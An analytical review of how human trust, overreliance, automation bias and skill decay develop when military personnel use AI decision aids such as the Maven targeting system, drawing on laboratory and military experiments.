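# How Human-Machine Teams in Combat Change Over Time: Evidence on Trust, Overreliance and Skill Decay

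## Decision aids in combat and the terms used to study them

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated system that share a task and depend on each other's output. Armed forces have had such teams for decades, in aircraft with autopilots and ships with automated air defences. In the 2020s they have spread to headquarters, where intelligence analysts and staff officers now do much of their targeting and planning with decision aids. A decision aid is software that offers an assessment or recommendation, which a person can accept or reject.

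The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built on software from the data company Palantir. A Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October. Many of these people will work with the system for months or years, some while an enemy tries to disrupt it. It is not yet known whether they will become better or worse at checking the software, or whether they could still do the job without it.

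### One recommendation, from satellite to strike order

Maven is an embedded decision aid, meaning that it is built into operators' normal tools so that they use it routinely. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton, 2026). An Army targeting officer traces the path of a single detection in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, drawing on exercises in 2023. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes what the operator sees.

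Suppose an enemy missile launcher is parked beside a road. A satellite passes over and takes an optical or radar image. Computer-vision algorithms scan the image for objects they can recognise, such as launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and draw a yellow box around each match. The whole staff can see the detection at once. An imagery analyst accepts or rejects it, and developers use those decisions to improve the model.

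The staff decide whether an accepted detection becomes a target by comparing it with criteria that the commander approved in advance: a list of the enemy equipment most worth hitting, standards for how good the information must be, and a table of what to attack and how. If it qualifies, it moves to a part of Maven named Target Workbench, where the staff rank it against other targets. Maven also ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike it, and the operator can compare them on time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request then goes up the chain of command. Once a commander approves it, the target data go to the firing unit's computer, and the operator watches the result through the same interface. In a January 2023 exercise, the corps sent targets this way to an artillery brigade at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and the brigade fired live rounds.

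People exercise judgement at several points on this path, but on different things. The analyst looks at an image, while the approving officer sees a detection that a colleague has already accepted, with a recommended weapon attached. An officer who objects is therefore disagreeing with the colleague as well as the algorithm. How much work remains for people also varies between armed forces. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan in May 2026 that a military could automate the steps around the operator's approval to the point where approving the target connects sensor to weapon (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

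The attraction of decision aids is speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and observation of one of its exercises, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing, and it gives no figure for how often operators catch a wrong detection.

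### Is it a team?

Researchers disagree about whether software of this kind should be called a teammate. The fullest case for the term is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which an expert committee wrote for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The committee holds that team members must depend on one another in carrying out a common goal, and that the machine needs some autonomy in its part of the work. A rifle or a map is therefore not a team member, however much a soldier depends on it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that calling software a teammate leads users to expect too much of it, and he prefers the term "supertools". The committee kept the team metaphor because it draws attention to coordination, but held that people should have authority over the AI. Maven is a borderline case because analysts depend on the boxes it draws and their verdicts improve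 the model, but the software has little autonomy.

The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform a person or a machine working alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. Thirty years of research gave reason to doubt that these conditions would be met. The committee noted that people are poor at monitoring complex automation, and it listed biased decisions and declining manual skills among the known problems.

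### The basic terms

*Trust* is a person's belief or attitude about how far they can depend on a system. An analyst trusts the detector over open desert if they expect nine out of ten yellow boxes there to contain a real vehicle. *Reliance* is whether the person follows, checks or ignores the system's output. The analyst relies on the detector when they accept a box without opening the drone video.

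*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. A well-calibrated analyst accepts the detector's boxes quickly in clear weather and checks each one in snow, if the detector does badly in snow. Probasco found something similar in the 18th Airborne Corps, where soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) point out that too little trust does harm as well as too much, because it wastes time and leaves a capable system unused.

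*Overreliance* means depending on a system more than its reliability warrants, as when the analyst keeps accepting boxes at the clear-weather pace after the snow has started. *Automation bias* is narrower here: the tendency to use automated output in place of one's own search and judgement, as when an analyst looks only inside the yellow boxes and no longer scans the rest of the image. (Some authors use the term for overreliance in general.) *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a *commission error*, the person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a fuel truck that the software has labelled a launcher. In an *omission error*, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning, for example by not reporting a launcher in plain view that the software did not box.

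A commission error does not by itself prove overreliance. In a hypothetical case, a detector is right 95 times in 100, and a hurried analyst working alone is right 85 times. Following the detector every time is the better policy, because it produces five errors per hundred instead of 15. If snow lowers the detector's accuracy to 70 in 100 while the analyst's stays at 85, the same habit becomes overreliance.

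*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of automated advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, after one embarrassing false alarm, an officer might send every detection for manual review by people whose record is worse than the software's. *Skill decay* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after little or no practice. An analyst who has relied on the software's yellow boxes for a year may need twice as long as before to search a raw image when the network goes down.

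### Trust and reliance can come apart

Trust only partly determines reliance, according to the National Academies, although many studies treat reliance as a measure of trust. Trust combines with other attitudes, such as self-confidence, to form an intention, and workload and task demands then help determine what the person does. An officer with 72 seconds per decision may doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway. Another may trust the software completely and still check every detection because the unit's rules require it. The first officer would report low trust on a questionnaire but show high reliance in the system's logs. Critics of AI targeting fear that approval will become a formality in this way. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports this concern alongside a 2026 strike on an Iranian school, for which the most likely cause was outdated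 intelligence maps.

Relying on a system can be sensible even when trust in it is low. The National Academies cite work showing that a person may do well to rely on a system that performs worse than they would, if this frees their attention for something more important. Well-calibrated trust also does not guarantee good results. If the analyst and the detector miss the same camouflaged launchers, the analyst will not find them by knowing when to doubt the detector.

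Careful experiments measure trust and reliance separately. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of displays that explain warnings of cyber intrusion on drones, measured trust by questionnaire and reliance by logging each participant's decision before and after using the display. It also used two ratios to separate warranted from blind reliance. The first is how often participants kept their initial answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. An operator who doubts ten false detections but accepts four of them after using the display scores 0.6. The second is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. A low score on the first ratio points to overreliance, and a low score on the second points to aversion. Counting how often people agree with the software cannot distinguish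 between these problems.

### Why one test cannot settle the matter

All of these quantities can change while an operator stays in the same post. Trust is partly learned from experience, and the National Academies report that failures affect it more than successes do and that it may take time to recover after a failure. A test in the week after a bad false alarm could therefore give a different result from the same test two months later. Checking the software's output is also a habit, and it rarely turns up an error when the software is usually right. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, warn that officers may stop cross-checking information because they assume the system has done it for them. Unaided skill may be fading over the same months, and nobody will notice the loss while the system is running.

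The software also changes. During Maven's development with the 18th Airborne Corps, engineers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. At that pace, an operator who stayed two years would see about eight rounds of changes, any of which might make earlier experience unreliable. The National Academies concluded that the Pentagon's staged testing, first during development and then in operational trials, is inadequate for such systems. They wanted tests with users before each software update and further testing after deployment, because a model can lose accuracy even without an update when it is used in a region or conditions unlike those in its training data.

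Personnel rotation also changes units. Some of the people who learned to read raw imagery leave, and their replacements may have trained with Maven from the start. If the replacements never learned to read imagery unaided, the unit's ability to do so could fall without any individual getting worse. An enemy who learns how the system works will also look for ways to jam or deceive it.

A one-time comparison measures people once, usually in two or more groups. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, for example, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy took a survey with a target-identification task in May 2025. They finished in a median time of 12 minutes, and the researchers compared them with members of the public who had done the same task. This design can show whether the groups differed when tested, but not what the same cadets would do as officers after a year with a real system.

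A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly. Suppose a group of operators catches eight out of ten planted errors in January and five out of ten in June. A single test in June would not show whether the operators had got worse or had always performed at that level. Comparing novices with veterans in June is a weak substitute, because operators who disliked the software may have moved to other jobs, and the veterans may have trained before it arrived. Even with repeated measurement, the software and the tempo of work also change between January and June, so the researcher still has to work out which change affected the results.

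### The missing direct evidence

Searches of the public literature have found no study that tracked operators' trust, reliance and unaided skill as they used an embedded decision aid in combat. The latest search covered only preprints posted since June 2025, so it could have missed an older or obscure study. Classified work and unreleased military evaluations would not appear in these searches.

In 2022 the National Academies called for research on how the performance of human-AI teams changes over work sessions, shifts, software updates and longer periods. They noted that researchers had made long-term field studies of all-human military teams since the 1950s and 1960s. Their review set 57 research objectives over as much as 15 years, and the period for the most urgent ends in about 2027. Meanwhile, the number of Maven users doubled in nine months. Kahn and colleagues still describe the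 evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the flaws of these systems are "not yet well understood".

The remaining evidence is indirect and supports some conclusions better than others. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause of overreliance because the researcher controls when the system is wrong, but most last about an hour and nobody's life depends on the answer. Experiments with military personnel study the right people but are similarly short. Some studies of civilian work follow the same users for weeks or months, though *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) observes that they examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. Research on skill loss in other occupations is a better guide to that question, although the tasks differ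 from targeting. Accident records come from real operations with real stakes, but investigators write them after something has gone wrong, so they contain few cases in which an operator caught the error in time.

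## Laboratory experiments on overreliance

Most of what researchers know about overreliance comes from one kind of experiment. Volunteers do a simulated job with an automated aid that is usually right, but at moments the researchers have chosen, it gives no advice or wrong advice. A second group does the same job without the aid, or with a different one, so the researchers can tell whether the aid caused the errors. NASA funded the classic studies of the 1990s with automated cockpits in mind. Their simulators ran on desktop computers and used no modern AI, but experiments with AI advice in 2026 have found similar errors.

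### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They had to do a manual tracking task, manage the fuel and catch any malfunctions in the aircraft's systems that an automated monitoring routine missed, all at the same time. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

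After about 20 minutes, people with an automated routine of constant reliability were much worse at noticing its misses than people with one whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. It may only require an aid that never seems to change, since the constant condition included a routine that performed poorly throughout.

When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and participants detected the misses efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on other tasks competing for people's attention. A staff officer who approves targets between radio calls might be more prone to it than an imagery analyst whose whole job is to check yellow boxes.

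### Missed events and wrong instructions

This kind of monitoring task can reveal omission errors but not commission errors, because the aid never recommends a wrong action. The experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) used an aid that also made recommendations. Skitka's final project report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

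Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. They also watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The eight trials included 100 events and took a little over an hour in total. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six more. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so students could check the aid against them on the same screen.

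The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They relied on the aid this heavily even though they trusted it less than its record justified, guessing on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

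Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about the design of modern cockpits. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. Over all 100 events, however, Skitka found that the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses on average against 83.68 for the unaided students. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked. They gave about two fewer when the aid stayed silent and about four fewer when it gave wrong instructions, which left a net gain of about five.

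If people kept making errors at the same rates, the aid would stop being worth having once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats every event as equally important, and the result would be very different if following one wrong instruction could kill somebody.

### Why the rare error gets through

The usual explanation is that the more reliable an aid is, the less often checking it reveals an error. If verifying a recommendation takes 30 seconds, an operator finds an average of one error per five minutes of checking when the aid is wrong one time in ten. When the aid is wrong one time in a thousand, finding an error takes more than eight hours on average. Almost every check confirms the advice, so the operator checks less and spends the time on other work. This usually causes no harm because the aid is nearly always right, so the operator concludes that the lighter checking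 is enough and then misses the rare error when it occurs.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a feedback loop in which correct advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and the lack of bad consequences reinforces the habit of checking less. A failure sets off a loop in the opposite direction, which they expected to be much stronger.

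Checking less can be perfectly sensible. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if the error goes through, and *c* is the cost of the check. When an aid improves from one error in ten to one in a thousand, *p* falls a hundredfold. If *L* is a wasted minute, the operator is right to stop checking. If *L* is a strike on the wrong building, the check may still be worth far more than 30 seconds. Daily work gives an operator plenty of experience of *c* and some of *p*, but hardly any of *L*.

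The Berlin researchers could observe this process closely because their simulation logged every mouse click. In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault, and some versions also listed the necessary actions or carried them out. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on particular tank levels and flow readings, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. The students first spent four and a half hours learning the system. On the second day, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and then misdiagnosed the next one. Between 36 and 50 per cent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, depending on the version of the aid. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

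The click records only partly support the explanation. Students checked less over time, but the readings they dropped were useful rather than essential. They still opened about 93 per cent of the readings they needed, though they skipped more of these when a check was complicated. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to recognise the error. Students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual on each reading.

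In the second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis, and six of these had skipped part of the check. Four had opened all the readings but could not recall them correctly; three of them remembered the gas flow as normal when it had been much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for accepting its diagnosis.

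So people can keep carrying out checks after they have stopped paying attention. A rule that officers must open the source image before they approve a target would not by itself prevent this. In their review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) also gave attention the central role in complacency and automation bias. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

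### Training with failures

Warnings and reminders seem to do little to prevent commission errors. In another experiment in the NASA report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. Skitka found that telling them they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference to their commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. The co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch gauges, which may be similar to the position of a second officer on a busy staff.

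If people check an aid too little because they have never seen it fail, letting them see failures should help more than a warning. The Berlin laboratory first tested this with false diagnoses. One group saw the aid make some during training, while the other heard only that it might fail. The group that had seen failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but it did not look for faults any more than the other group when the aid reported none.

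Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran the reverse experiment with 24 engineering students in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). During training, half of the students saw the aid miss two faults out of ten. The other half were warned that it could fail, but saw it catch all ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid gave nine correct alerts and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22 per cent and 18 per cent respectively. Experiencing one real failure had apparently prepared the warning-only students better than the warning had.

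The test ended with a false diagnosis, and here the training made no difference. About three-quarters of the students followed the diagnosis, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough. Still, both Berlin experiments suggest that people learned to distrust the function that had failed them but kept trusting the rest of the aid. If the same is true of targeting software, an exercise in which it mistakenly boxes fuel trucks as launchers will teach analysts to doubt the boxes, but not to search the rest of the image. To learn that, they would need practice with images in which the software has missed launchers.

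How long does such a lesson last? In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 students followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 for whom it was the first. The early failure caused a sharp drop in trust, which recovered slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated. Checking did not slip back in the same way. Over two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, and the others 92 per cent. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the lesson was wearing off. (Both of the students who were caught a second time had seen 20 correct diagnoses in between, and none of those who had seen only five were caught. That might be a sign of fading, but two people are too few to tell.)

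Parasuraman and Manzey state in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later Berlin result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students with experience of failure were not immune. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" itself suggests a misleading diagnosis, and that organisations then turn to training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. For example, the students who looked at the right readings but did not take them in were already following the procedure.

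### Does more automation make failures worse?

Designers can also change how much the aid does. Researchers commonly divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. In Maven, drawing a yellow box is part of analysis, while ranking the available weapons helps with the choice of action. The automated path from approval to weapon that Palantir representatives described would automate the last stage too.

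*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, people performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. This trade-off became known as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

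Experiments disagree on whether more automated aids lead to more overreliance. Manzey and colleagues cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, in which wrong advice did more harm if the aid recommended a response than if it only said where the ice was, and a similar result for command-and-control decisions. In another study they cite, however, people with the most automated aid spent more time cross-checking it. Their own first experiment had mixed results. Students with the most automated aid were the fastest to issue a correct repair order, at 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other aids, and they skipped more steps of the hardest checks. Yet they were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, with 36 per cent doing so compared with 43 and 50 per cent of those using the less automated versions. Each group had only 14 people, so the differences between these percentages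 mean very little.

The human-factors researcher David Kaber raised this inconsistency as a reason to doubt that degrees of automation are much use to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that the trade-off model could meet some of these concerns if it were simplified in some respects and elaborated in others. Jamieson and Skraaning, also responding to Kaber, are more sceptical of the whole approach. They doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce in advance. They would rather study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find.

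Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the lumberjack effect with nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and reported that it did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues answered that this was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation used and the lack of a measure of routine performance, and they suspected that the study had too little statistical power to detect an effect.

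One clear advantage of the nuclear study is that its participants were professionals doing something close to their real job. But a single experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none, especially if it is small. The meta-analysis is broader, but its results may not carry over to a control room or a military headquarters. It seems reasonable to treat the lumberjack effect as a risk that testers should look for in each new system, without assuming they will find it.

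### Wrong advice from AI

Recent experiments have mostly replaced the simulated gauges with advice from an AI model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies that measure whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Of 729 search results, 22 studies met the review's criteria. Most were published between 2023 and 2025, and 20 used novices. Researchers tried various ways to improve people's reliance on AI. Seven studies reported a benefit, five reported harm and six found no clear effect.

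Most of these studies also had people work in steps, typically answering once before they saw the AI's advice and again afterward, as in the study of drone-intrusion displays. An analyst using Maven instead sees the image with the yellow box already on it, and so has no earlier answer to defend.

An experiment by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, comes closer to a military task. Seventeen people watched the view from a drone through virtual-reality headsets, in six blocks of eight minutes. A marker appeared over each object as it came into view, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The participants had two and a half seconds to make their own judgement. When the AI was right, they were correct 87 to 90 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50 per cent with a fast assistant, about chance level, and to 61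 per cent with a slower one. Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own impression first. However, the slower assistant was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of reliability.

They then combined the individual answers by computer to simulate teams. Teams of eight completely overcame wrong advice from the slow assistant, but reached only 74 per cent accuracy when the fast one gave wrong advice. Adding people protects a team only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and the fast assistant tended to lead everyone to the same one. Skitka's pairs, who did no better than students working alone, may have had a similar problem. This matters for any headquarters that counts several approvals as independent checks when everyone involved has seen the same recommendation.

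People with professional knowledge can also over-rely on automated advice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) cites an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which clinicians benefited from correct AI recommendations but became less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Skitka found the same pattern among students using a much cruder aid.

### Two hours with an aid

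In the classic experiments, people used the aid for about two hours at most during the test itself. Skitka's eight trials totaled 67 minutes, and Baker's six blocks totaled 48. The Berlin students came in on two or three separate days but spent much of that time in training. Someone who uses Maven all day would exceed two hours of use on the first morning.

Sessions of this length are too short to simulate a highly reliable aid. In the test by Bahner and colleagues, 14 faults occurred in 100 minutes. At that pace, a thousand recommendations would take about 119 hours, or three working weeks. An experimenter with one afternoon must therefore make the aid fail far more often than a good system would, or insert a single error after a short run of correct advice. In both cases, participants have little time to learn how reliable the aid is.

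Short sessions also leave it unclear how overreliance develops. If people gradually check less as they receive more correct advice, they should be more likely to follow wrong advice after a long run of correct advice than after a short one. The decline that Parasuraman and colleagues saw after 20 minutes fits this, but the Berlin results do not. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20. Bahner's students opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings, and the figure did not change reliably between the first faults and the ninth. They had already practised with an aid whose diagnoses were always right, so their checking may have fallen before the measurements began. These data do not provide a trend that anyone could project over a year.

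Longer use might make overreliance worse, but it might also give operators time to learn where the system is weak, as soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps did when they noticed that the weather affected an algorithm. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually take months or years to develop in real work, and that it is difficult to say how compressing them into a few hours changed their strength. They suspect that their experiments may underestimate how hard it is for people to go back to working without the aid. It is also unclear whether the benefit of seeing a failure lasts beyond the session. It lasted for two hours in Berlin, but nobody tested the students again a month later to see whether they were still checking.

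## Single-session experiments with military personnel

The volunteers in the Berlin experiments were engineering students, and nobody was harmed if the simulated life-support system failed. Soldiers and pilots might treat a doubtful recommendation more carefully, since they train for decisions that can kill people. But they might also be more likely to over-rely on AI. Kahn and colleagues give several reasons to expect this of officers, including the pressure to decide quickly and a lack of technical knowledge of how AI fails. Few published experiments have tested military participants, and their results differ on whether the bigger problem is too much reliance or too little.

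### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They reused the design of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. In that study, overreliance resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. To compare the cadets fairly with the earlier sample, the researchers selected the 702 people in it who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

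Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five were easier. In the hardest cases the picture hid one feature completely, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

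After each answer, participants received a message with the opinion of a team member, either an AI or a human analyst. The message described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

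Suppose a cadet correctly labels an aircraft friendly and is then told that a well-tested algorithm has identified it as an enemy. Switching to "enemy" would be a commission error. On the easier aircraft, cadets made this error in 3.9 per cent of the trials that Kahn and colleagues analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants always answered before they received advice.

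Cadets also responded to what the message said about testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of good calibration, but the description was only a sentence on a screen, and the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Cadets who believe such descriptions are well calibrated only if the people who write them are honest and well informed.

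### What the percentages are percentages of

The cadets' 3.9 per cent comes from 20 errors in 516 trials. The AI was right in about half of those trials, so it could not have misled anyone in them. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI. The predicted error rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

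| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all analysed trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of the same error when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all analysed trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Accuracy in the practice round | 77% | 52% |

A headquarters needs the rate in the second row to estimate how many errors will get past its staff. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, staff would follow about four of the wrong ones at the cadets' rate and about nine at the public's rate. Using the 3.9 per cent figure by mistake would give an estimate of only two.

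Even 8.3 per cent may be too low, because the trials with wrong advice seem to include some in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. Those participants had no correct answer to abandon. If people were as accurate in the main task as in practice, about 11 per cent of cadets who started with the right answer would have switched after wrong advice, compared with about 35 per cent of the public who did so. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the gap between the groups may be wider than the published rates indicate.

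The figures in the third row are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call this outcome algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were just as prone to it as the public. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals seem too high for that. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier aircraft, and advice came from an AI in four of the nine conditions, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. An AI that is right at random half the time should contradict the first answer in only about half of these, but the reported total is 516. For the public, the expected number of trials with AI advice is 1,560, and the reported total is 1,592.

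If the totals do include every easier trial with AI advice, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", read that the AI agreed and moved on would count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets would have received correct advice in about 258 trials, and they kept their first answer in 229 of those. People who responded so sensibly in other ways are unlikely to have rejected a correct second opinion nine times out of ten. Most of them probably had the right answer already. The 44.4 per cent is therefore not a usable estimate of how often cadets reject good advice, and its similarity to the public's figure does not show that the groups are equally averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

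### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues favour the explanation that West Point's education, which includes teaching about AI, made the cadets better calibrated, but they say they cannot prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is stronger than the evidence supports, because the experiment compared people who were already at West Point with people who were not, and did not train anyone.

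Skill at identifying aircraft, rather than education in AI, may explain the cadets' results. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public got 52 per cent, which is about chance level. Because the AI was right half the time, switching to its answer made little difference to the accuracy of a participant who was guessing, but greatly reduced that of a cadet who was usually right. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was, but they presumably had some idea of how sure they were of their own answers. A participant who could see that the wing tips did not match could reject the AI's claim that they did without any education in AI.

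After the regression adjusted for practice accuracy, the difference between the groups remained, with the cadets' odds of following wrong advice about 60 per cent lower. This is evidence against skill being the whole explanation. But practice accuracy was measured on only five aircraft, and half of all people who guess will get at least three right. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the effect of skill.

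The same regression also casts doubt on the training explanation. If knowledge of AI protected people from wrong advice, participants with a stronger AI background should have made fewer errors than others in their group. But neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted errors. West Point may well teach something else that helps, such as a habit of checking before acting. In that case, another army that copied its AI courses might not see fewer errors.

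The three years between the surveys are another problem. The public took part in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter, because the aircraft task requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. Yet they also attribute part of the cadets' stronger AI background to the spread of AI tools since 2022. By May 2025, many civilians in their early twenties had seen a chatbot give a confidently worded wrong answer, and they might have been as wary as the cadets if tested then.

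The groups differed in other ways that are hard to adjust for. The cadets all attended one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets received a little course credit for taking part, and fewer than half of the 529 who were invited completed the survey.

Testing cadets before and after their AI courses would help show the courses' effect, particularly if some cadets took them a term later than others. For now, Skitka's NASA experiment is better evidence that training can reduce commission errors, because it assigned the training at random, but the reduction was modest. Michael Horowitz, one of the West Point researchers, told Defense One that the result suggests training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

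### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, examined decisions about whether to approve a strike, which carry higher stakes than identifying an aircraft in an online survey. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision aid that a military uses in targeting, including its interface and functions.

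The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the project description in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether officers would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the decision aid. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

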